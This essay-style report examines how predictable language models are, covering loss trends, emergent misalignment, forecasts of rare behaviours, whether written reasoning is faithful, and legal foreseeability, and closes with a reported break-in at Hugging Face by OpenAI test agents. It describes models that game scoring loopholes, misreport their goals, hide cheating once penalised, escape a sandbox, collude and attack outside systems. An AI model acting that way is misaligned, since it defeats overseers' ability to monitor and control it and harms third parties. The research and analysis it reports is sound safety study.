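By 2026, loss was the standard example of something predictable about language models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published that November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the company's loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5 and argued that developers could use loss as a shared measure of progress.

Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR, plotted the figures against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token had been growing by about 2% a year and was now growing by about 17%. The ratio depends on how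 one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

Extending the old line for nine months past the break would have predicted a fall in loss of 0.017, while the new line gives 0.117. This difference doesn't show that the scaling laws failed, because METR's lines relate loss to the calendar, and progress over time also depends on a company's spending and the methods it invents. OpenAI may have forecast each model's loss accurately from small runs, even though outsiders who extended the calendar trend were far off. A chart of the same losses against training compute would help to settle this, and Raschka says he would love to see one.

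In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gw gives an easily followed explanation of the break, arguing that it fits what people already knew about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. Then, around March 2026, it had a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company in that position has a stock of unused improvements and spare computing power, so one would expect several quick gains in a row. gw offers this as the default hypothesis rather than established fact, and wrote the post after the graph appeared, so hindsight bias is a concern. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape may be an artefact of measurement, but expresses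 doubt about this.

Still, gw's argument shows that a fitted line gives no reason why the next model should fall on it, and so no hint of what would make its predictions fail. Someone who knew why loss had been falling slowly could at least have said what to watch for.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave most of people's questions about a new model unanswered. Loss measures the model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength at that point but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement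 learning. Conversely, Techkoll reports that when loss began to fall faster in 2026, two general indices of capability showed no matching change in trend. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, and that using it better can raise test scores while loss barely changes.

Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The forecast of GPT-4's programming ability is a partial exception, because it tied that ability to computing power and so indirectly to loss. But nobody seems to have made such forecasts for a wide range of abilities.

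Direct trends in ability have also needed revision. METR first estimated that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* now puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold at the old rate and 116-fold at the new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested trend curves by how well they predicted data held back from the fit. It found an acceleration in three of four measures, around the time developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning and written reasoning. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

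### Narrow training with broad effects

None of these curves covers how a model will treat its users. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues, reported the most discussed surprise of that kind.

They gave GPT-4o, an ordinary helpful model, a little extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user who seems to be a novice asks for code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. The team then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. Owain Evans, the paper's senior author, described the results on the podcast AXRP (2025). When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model sometimes chose leading Nazis. When told that the user was bored, it sometimes suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills. It gave such answers about 6% of the time on a set of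 questions that the team had registered in advance, and about 20% on a selected set. The original model practically never gave such answers.

The team ran controls to find out which part of the data mattered. A model trained on the same requests with secure code gave bad answers perhaps 1 or 2% of the time. When the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, most of the effect disappeared, though the code was just as flawed.

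Before releasing the paper, they also surveyed AI researchers and safety researchers. According to the announcement that accompanied the paper, respondents judged how surprising each result in a long list of possible experimental results would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and respondents weren't told which were real. They rated the real results as highly surprising, particularly the mentions of Hitler and the hostility toward humans. Evans told AXRP that people "really did not predict this kind of thing".

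This design deals well with hindsight bias, because the respondents judged the result without knowing that it had happened. But when Evans described the survey to 80,000 Hours in 2026, he called it a "little survey" and gave neither the number of respondents nor their average rating. The respondents also rated surprise instead of stating probabilities, so nobody can calculate a surprisal or check their calibration. An outcome that they thought had a 10% chance and one that they thought had a 0.1% chance might both have been rated very surprising. And people working through a long list are unlikely to think about each item for hours.

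The better evidence that this was hard to foresee comes from the years before the survey. Evans says that nobody had noticed the tendency before November 2024, although it wasn't hard to discover and suitable models had probably existed for some time. He isn't aware of any theory or argument that predicted it. His team found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Many researchers had spent years thinking about how a model might become misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers don't want, and they had a strong motive to think of this possibility. The closest precedent may be Cleo Nardo's essay *The Waluigi Effect* (2023), which argued that a model trained to play a well-behaved character becomes easy to flip into the opposite one. But the essay was mainly about prompts, and its argument falls well short of predicting that training a model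 to write code with security holes would affect its choice of dinner guests.

### Explaining the effect, and forecasting it

Evans has since offered an explanation that most people can follow. A language model answers as a character, the assistant. Training the model on insecure code makes it more likely to write such code, and one way this can happen is that the character becomes more malicious in general.

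Bayes' theorem shows why the general change might win. Suppose that the model starts by giving a broadly malicious assistant a probability of 1 in 10,000, and an assistant that is malicious only about code, and a saint otherwise, 1 in 10 million. Both hide a flaw in half of their programs, while a helpful assistant does so in 1%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of both malicious characters, relative to the helpful one, by 50. After three examples the broadly malicious assistant is ahead of the helpful one by

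(1/10,000) × 50³ = 12.5 to 1.

The assistant that is malicious only about code is still a thousand times less likely than the broadly malicious one, and more examples won't change that ratio, because both fit the data equally well.

The numbers are invented, and training a network isn't literally Bayesian updating. The argument correctly predicts the kind of behaviour but greatly overestimates how often it occurs, since it predicts a model that is malicious almost all the time. Evans points out that the training examples look very different from ordinary conversation, which may be why the model often keeps its usual character in conversation. He also told AXRP that a newer model, GPT-4.1, gave bad answers far more often, perhaps 60% of the time by his recollection. He accepts that nobody really knows why the figures are what they are.

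*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports experiments that support part of this account. The researchers looked for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the bad character and was already present before fine-tuning. When they removed this pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, bad answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model with no fine-tuning, bad answers rose with the amount added, up to 45.4%. So the fine-tuning seems to have used something the model had learned earlier, much as Evans supposed.

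Emergent misalignment is easy to reproduce. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on three narrow subjects and asked each model 168 unrelated questions, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. By then, rates well above zero were easy to predict.

*Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, raises a difficulty for the idea that the model infers malice. Its researchers fine-tuned models on odd but harmless preferences. After training on unusual aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were scored as misaligned, as were 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on a taste for toilet humour. An earlier study had reported 4.01% for deliberately misaligned code. A possible reply from Evans is that recommending terrible films may be the worst thing a bad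 character can do when someone asks about films. But an explanation that fits harmless data so easily is not much use for predicting which data will cause misalignment. The rate also shifts substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, according to work cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still open.

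Statistical forecasts have made some progress. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how badly the models would answer those questions afterwards. This is useful because misalignment varies across questions. The result also means that some of the information needed for a forecast was present before fine-tuning, though not in a form that anyone could have read. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether the generalisation is really "emergent" from the base model's perspective.

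Evans made a forecast by reasoning from an earlier experiment, and it held up. Daniel Filan, interviewing him for AXRP in 2025, suggested training a model on a mix of bad code and good answers to ordinary questions, so that it would learn to misbehave only on code. Evans hadn't done many experiments like that, but his team had trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared, and the model gave bad answers only when the phrase was there. He reasoned that the mix might therefore produce a model that was misaligned on coding tasks but looked fine otherwise, and that tests in ordinary language could miss the misalignment.

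A year later Evans told 80,000 Hours that his team had found this. Diluting the bad data made the model seem almost fully aligned until a question resembled the original training. In one version, most of the data was normal recipes, but every recipe with fish or seafood contained something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about making money quickly in the maritime industry. Evans had said only that this might happen, without giving a probability, but he had named the kind of behaviour, the reason for it and the tests that would miss it.

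The same team has since been surprised again. It fine-tuned a model to answer with 19th-century bird names that are no longer used, and the model began to behave as if it were living in that century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing the period's views about women. Evans says they discovered this by accident. It works with some models and not others, and they don't know why. After emergent misalignment, they could expect that narrow data might change a model's whole character, but they didn't predict this particular character. They later produced such a change on purpose, and did so easily. Training on ninety innocuous facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, was enough to make a model call itself Adolf Hitler and defend his politics.

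### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A developer may test a model on thousands of questions before release, but users will then ask it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict from a small test how a model would behave at the larger scale.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has some probability p of producing a given bad behaviour, which may be far too small to show up in a single trial. The researchers estimate p by sampling repeatedly, or by calculating the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful text. They then convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory suggests that, for the most dangerous questions, the logarithm of the fraction of questions scoring above ψ should lie close to a straight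 line when plotted against ψ. They fit this line to the worst questions in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose that the worst question in 100 scores −2.5 and the worst in 1,000 scores −2. Each tenfold increase in questions then adds 0.5 to the highest score. Converting back to probabilities gives:

| Questions asked | Highest score | Chance of the behaviour on the worst question |
|---|---|---|
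| 1,000 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | −1 | 6.6% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

A tester who tried each of the first thousand questions once would very probably see nothing wrong, but the measured probabilities indicate that problems may appear among the million questions.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. They found that the forecasts could predict behaviour at up to a thousand times as many questions as the test had used. This is a considerable success for prediction, and it applies to the kind of rare event that people later retell as a story. However, the method requires someone to name the behaviour first, and it assumes that users will ask the same mix of questions as the testers. For example, a tester in 2024 who had not thought of dinner invitations for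 Nazis would not have measured their probability.

### People as predictors

Most people who use a language model see a few of its answers and form an impression of what else it can do. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people a question, told them whether it had been answered correctly, and asked how likely a correct answer to a different question was. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks.

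People generalised consistently enough that a statistical model could predict their judgments. But language models often don't have the pattern of strengths that people infer. Someone who sees a language model answer a college physics question correctly will reasonably expect it to get arithmetic right, as a person usually would, but that expectation is unreliable for many models.

Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes do much more harm than successes do good, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse than weaker ones on the questions people choose to give them. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, it's worth relying on a model only for questions where its chance of success is above 90%. A strong model's impressive answers make people confident about many more questions, including some where it fails. The people in this study were reasoning from a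 handful of answers, and nobody had told them how the models work, so the study measures everyday expectations, not what a careful expert could achieve.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, built a public test of the same skill in 2023. His *GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* gives visitors a series of tasks and asks them to state the probability that GPT-4 will get each one right before they see its answer. It scores each forecast by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the visitor gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.69. A forecast of 90% scores 0.11 if GPT-4 gets the task right and 2.30 if it doesn't, so a visitor who always says 90% does better than one who always says 50% only if GPT-4 gets more than 73% of the tasks right. Visitors chose to take part, and Carlini picked the tasks, probably favouring interesting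 ones, so the scores don't measure how predictable GPT-4 is in ordinary use.

Paid and selected forecasters have also greatly underestimated how fast models would improve. In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that models would reach by the following June. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model then scored about 7%. The forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, a surprisal of 5.4 bits for the forecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. These errors are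 poor evidence that a given model is hard to predict, because the forecasts were about the progress of a whole industry, which also depends on money and inventions.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, is a closer test of reasoning about machines. The researchers collected pairs of research ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which idea had performed better on a set of tests. On ideas about language processing, the 25 experts they recruited chose correctly 48.9% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers also fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 64.4% of the same questions right.

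This study comes closest of all these to supporting the view that human-legible reasoning predicts machines badly. The experts knew the field, the answer was fixed in advance, and the cases didn't come from a collection of surprises. The evidence is limited because published ideas are mostly ones that somebody already thought promising, which makes it hard to tell which idea in a pair would work better, and because the experts had only descriptions, not the code or the results of small trials. Off-the-shelf models, including o3, did no better than chance on the full set of pairs, even with the same search tool. The trained model did well because it had learned from thousands of past results, but it's hard to say what it learned from them.

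### Written reasoning as a basis for prediction

Recent models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and many will explain an answer if asked. If the text reflects what drives the behaviour, a person could read it and predict what the model will do next or in a similar case. Somebody has to run the model to get the text, so this isn't prediction by reasoning alone.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much such explanations help. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it will also answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. The researchers generated follow-up questions like this one and checked whether the model's answers matched what people inferred, a property they called counterfactual simulatability. The explanations often led people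 to the wrong prediction, and the ones people found more plausible did not lead to more accurate predictions.

Newer models do better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Harry Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics, with other language models standing in for the human reader. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

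gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a reader predicts 80% of the answers correctly without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 25%, because the explanation removes a quarter of the reader's errors. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model, even a stronger one, which suggests that it contains some information an outside observer can't easily supply. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading.

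A model's explanation can omit what a reader needs to predict its answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a few worked multiple-choice examples, with the options ordered so that the correct answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A) on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. Someone who read only that reasoning would have mispredicted the models' answers once the options were reordered.

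Chen, by then at Anthropic, led a similar study of models trained to reason at length. When a hint in the question changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The team also trained a model in six settings, each with a loophole in its scoring. The model learned to use the loopholes on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

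These tasks were easy enough to do without writing anything down, which may matter a great deal, because a model that has to work through many steps in writing will find it harder to leave out the important ones. In March 2025, Bowen Baker, who had led the hide-and-seek project, and colleagues at OpenAI reported the results of monitoring a model that was learning to cheat on long programming tasks. A second model that read the written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. Evans gives similar examples to 80,000 Hours. An Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks wrote that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, that people wouldn't like this, and that it would therefore say something else. It then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful assistant, a lie that a person reading the reasoning could have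 predicted.

The team at OpenAI also tried penalising the model for writing about cheating. This reduced the cheating somewhat at first, but with further training the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. The team advised developers not to put this kind of pressure on written reasoning because it would destroy what made the reasoning useful.

A developer could also do this by accident, for instance if a penalty meant for a model's actions were applied to its written reasoning too. The model might then discuss fewer shortcuts openly, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement. Anyone relying on the reasoning to predict shortcuts would miss more of them.

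## Unpredictability as a claim about responsibility

When a model harms someone after its developer has missed the warning signs, the developer may say that nobody could have foreseen it. This claim about prediction can also decide who bears the loss. In negligence cases, courts in many countries don't usually hold people liable for harm they couldn't reasonably have foreseen, so if a court accepts the claim, the injured person may get nothing. The developer gains most from the claim and also holds most of the evidence about it, such as test results and internal warnings, while the injured person usually knows only that the behaviour was surprising.

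### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument for excusing the makers of learning machines in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns behaves according to its experience as well as its design.
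3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour.
4. So they don't have the control that responsibility requires, and nobody else has it either.
5. Therefore, for some of the harm that learning machines do, we can't fairly hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thought that society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face this gap.

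The third step is true of exact outputs but much less plausible for kinds of behaviour. Suppose a lift learns where to wait from the habits of the people in a building. Its maker can't say which floor it will be on next Tuesday at 9:40. But if a separate switch cuts the motor whenever the doors are open, the maker can be confident that the lift won't move with its doors open, which is the prediction that matters for preventing injuries.

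The main reply to Matthias works even if his third step is true. If nobody can predict a machine, its maker can know this before releasing it, and can answer for the decision to release it anyway. Moral philosophers similarly hold that a driver who is too drunk to control the car when it crashes is still to blame for having chosen to drink and drive. The common law has long made people who keep tigers pay for the injuries the animals cause, because tigers are known to be unpredictable. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that whether there is ever a responsibility gap depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is.

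This reply makes the maker responsible for taking a risk, so it works only if taking the risk was wrong. Imagine a learning system that misses 2 tumours in every 1,000 scans, where doctors miss 5. A hospital that uses it is probably right to do so, but the system may still miss a tumour that a doctor would have found, and nobody seems to be to blame for that. Matthias is right that a gap in blame remains in such cases, though the same gap exists for medicines with rare side effects, and medicines don't learn. Lawmakers can still decide who pays. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer compensates people harmed by its product even if the manufacturer was not careless.

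### Enchanted determinism

In 2020 Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford, who study the social effects of AI, used the term "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents a system as superhumanly accurate and also says nobody can explain how it works. The sociologist Max Weber had described modern science as disenchanting the world, because it replaced magic with calculation. Campolo and Crawford argue that people now describe a kind of calculation as if it were magic. They think this shields the system's creators from accountability, while the system's supposed accuracy gives it power over the people it classifies.

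One of their cases is an attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov argued in 2018 that glasses, make-up and camera angle could account for much of the result, an explanation anyone can follow. If such a system were both more accurate than people and beyond explanation, critics would have nothing to examine.

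In *Beyond Human*, the philosopher Fazi (2021) quotes DeepMind's description of its Go program AlphaGo Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". She says she doesn't want simply to repeat the industry's claims about its products, but she takes the phrase seriously as a sign that such programs form abstractions for which people have no adequate equivalent. The evidence from Go is mixed, since AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard human corner sequences.

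Fazi also describes three sources of opacity identified by the information scholar Jenna Burrell. A company may keep a system secret, the public may lack the technical skill to understand it, or the mathematics may not match the way people reason. Only the third gives any support to Matthias's claim that prediction is impossible in principle. A company can end its secrecy whenever it likes, so it can't fairly use that secrecy to argue that nobody could have predicted the system's behaviour.

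Campolo and Crawford's charge doesn't fit everyone who calls machines surprising. Dharna and colleagues reported surprises partly to warn designers. METR went further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies and asked the companies to log them systematically. It also wants deeper investigations of the most serious incidents, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what "motives" drove the behaviour and how they arose from training. METR would have no reason to ask for this if it thought the behaviour was beyond explanation. Such reports also make it harder for any company to claim later that it didn't know this could happen.

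Campolo and Crawford could answer that they are criticising the effect of this talk, whatever the speaker intends. A warning that a product is too powerful to control also advertises the product. OpenAI called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot", which makes the event sound like a sign of future danger and leaves out who was running the test. But OpenAI also published a technical report on its own failures, which would be odd if it were trying to avoid blame. It seems better to judge speakers by whether they explain the causes of a failure and accept the burden of fixing them than by whether they use the word "unpredictable".

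### The kind of harm and its exact course

In negligence law, which deals with careless harm, the injured person must normally show that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused the damage. Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have anticipated the harm, matters mainly to duty and causation. Courts in many countries ask only whether the defendant should have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen.

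The standard British example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough for liability that anyone could have foreseen a child burning himself on a lamp, even though nobody would have expected an explosion.

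This rule is close to the distinction between predicting a kind of behaviour and predicting an exact output. A maker who couldn't have named the machine's next action may still be liable if the kind of harm was foreseeable. However, the result may depend on how broadly the judge describes the event. In *Doughty v Turner*, an English case decided a year after *Hughes*, a cover fell into a bath of molten chemicals at a factory. A splash was foreseeable, but a minute or two later a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt and burn a worker. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and the worker lost, although a splash could also have burned him with hot liquid.

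Whether a court finds harm foreseeable also depends on the evidence presented. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire. The owners of a damaged wharf sued and lost in 1961 because the court accepted that the fire was unforeseeable. Five years later, the owners of two damaged ships won in the same court over the same fire, after presenting evidence that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have seen a small risk. The wharf's owners had a reason not to argue this. Their own workers had been welding above the oil, so if the fire was foreseeable, the owners should have foreseen it too, and under the law at the time they would have received nothing.

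A risk can also be foreseeable and still too small to require any action. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. A person is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If better monitoring of a test costs $100,000 and would prevent a 1% chance of a $50 million loss, P × L is $500,000 and leaving out the monitoring is careless. Few courts do this sum with real numbers, but it shows why a forecast doesn't have to say that harm is likely.

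Under the reasonable person test, a maker's own surprise is no defence. The test resembles Abramson's condition for originality, which depends on what someone with the creator's resources could have foreseen. Judges and juries apply the test knowing what happened, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that they are therefore likely to overestimate how foreseeable it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's precautions against flooding. About three quarters of those who had to decide beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify more precautions. Most of those told that a flood had happened judged the decision not to take them negligent.

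### Who is able to foresee

The reasonable person is an ordinary person, and ordinary people may be bad at predicting AI. In *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), Rane argues that AI harm is hard to deal with in law because people don't instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, and the companies that could foresee it, given time and resources, have the least incentive to do so.

Rane supports the first half by pointing out that we predict other people by imagining what they think and want, which works because we share biology and much of our experience. We do the same with machines that sound human, and it often misleads us. One image classifier that seemed good at recognising wolves had learned to recognise snow, which was in the background of most of its wolf pictures. In an experiment, Anthropic's model Claude was put in charge of a vending machine and filled it with tungsten cubes, which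 a person would not do. Vafa and colleagues found that people infer the wrong strengths from a model's answers, which also supports Rane. But this is evidence about users' instincts. Someone who looked through the wolf pictures could have noticed the snow and foreseen the mistake.

Rane accepts this for makers, who can test their systems and who know "to expect the unexpected". But a company that tests for dangerous behaviour and finds some has created a record that an injured person's lawyer can use. If it never tests, a court may still decide that a reasonable company would have, but the lawyer then has to show what the tests would have found.

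Rane's remedy is a legal presumption that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. Makers could rebut it by publishing detailed studies of how their systems behave and letting independent researchers test them. Matthias uses nearly the same premise to excuse makers, but Rane's presumption would give them more to prove. There are precedents for this burden. Courts sometimes presume carelessness when the defendant controlled the thing that caused an injury, and product liability puts the burden on manufacturers partly because they know more about defects than customers do.

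The paper exaggerates in places. It says that the makers of the main closed systems publish no tests of how their models could go wrong, but OpenAI's published report on GPT-4 included such tests. It also says that a jury was unconvinced when Tesla blamed a driver for failing to prevent a fatal crash with its Autopilot engaged. In fact, the Florida jury's 2025 verdict put about two thirds of the fault on the driver and one third on Tesla.

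How well the excuse works seems to depend on the audience. Rane cites an experiment in which, after a robot did something unexpected, people working with it held the robot more accountable and their human teammates less. This gives Campolo and Crawford's charge some support. But after Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024.

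### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July as an "unprecedented cyber incident". The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, so Wiener's worry that understanding may come too late applies directly here.

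California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. One paragraph later, it says the same models "do not behave predictably". These statements are consistent if "foreseeable" refers to the kind of harm and "predictably" to the models' exact actions. The complaint treats OpenAI's knowledge that the models were unpredictable as a reason for more care, which is in effect the main reply to Matthias. It also rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as telling reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

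Someone could have predicted this kind of harm in a few steps. Researchers already expected almost any system trained on a score to find some exploit. These agents were good at breaking into computers, and OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards it puts on its public models. If the agents could reach the internet, they might break into something there that could help their score. METR (2026) investigated the incident in August with the research group Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been in contact. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. However, this reasoning is easy to construct in hindsight, and cheating inside a test is milder than attacking another company.

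Evidence from before the attack is more useful, because hindsight can't have produced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in its own technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. If so, staff had examples of nearly the same kind of behaviour and didn't need to imagine it. Outsiders can't tell how clear these signs were at the time, or how many false alarms there were around them.

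OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the complaint's most quoted figure, but it is weaker evidence of foresight. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other targets, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. But the complaint says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. An earlier incident that nobody had noticed couldn't have warned anybody, though it does support the separate charge that OpenAI's monitoring was poor. The number of tests is also missing, so the rate can't be calculated. The complaint also quotes current and former employees on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, but their statements are too general to show that anyone expected this break-in.

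OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, has published detailed technical and independent reports, and has strengthened its safeguards. In this public reply, OpenAI didn't claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The complaint about being singled out has some force, since METR found incidents at the other companies too. But it also helps California show foresight, because it implies that OpenAI knew about the challenge. Common practice isn't a complete defence in negligence. In 1932 Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind what care requires, and held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried them.

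Secrecy, the first of Burrell's sources of opacity, explains some of what outsiders don't know. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out the earlier weeks that matter most for foresight. Redwood Research says that OpenAI redacted information the investigators considered important, and that checking OpenAI's report was outside their task. The investigators also praised the company for sharing more data than it had at first. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

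The suit relies on California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws rather than on negligence, and seeks a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. Foresight may still matter a good deal. In a 2017 case over lead paint, a California appeal court upheld public nuisance claims against companies that had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. That ruling may be why the complaint repeatedly alleges that OpenAI knew. A public interest law group had already sued in September on a simpler basis, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

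Bonta wrote in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). By early December, no ruling or formal court answer from OpenAI was public. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand OpenAI's internal alerts and messages from June and early July, which would show what its staff had noticed and expected to happen next.
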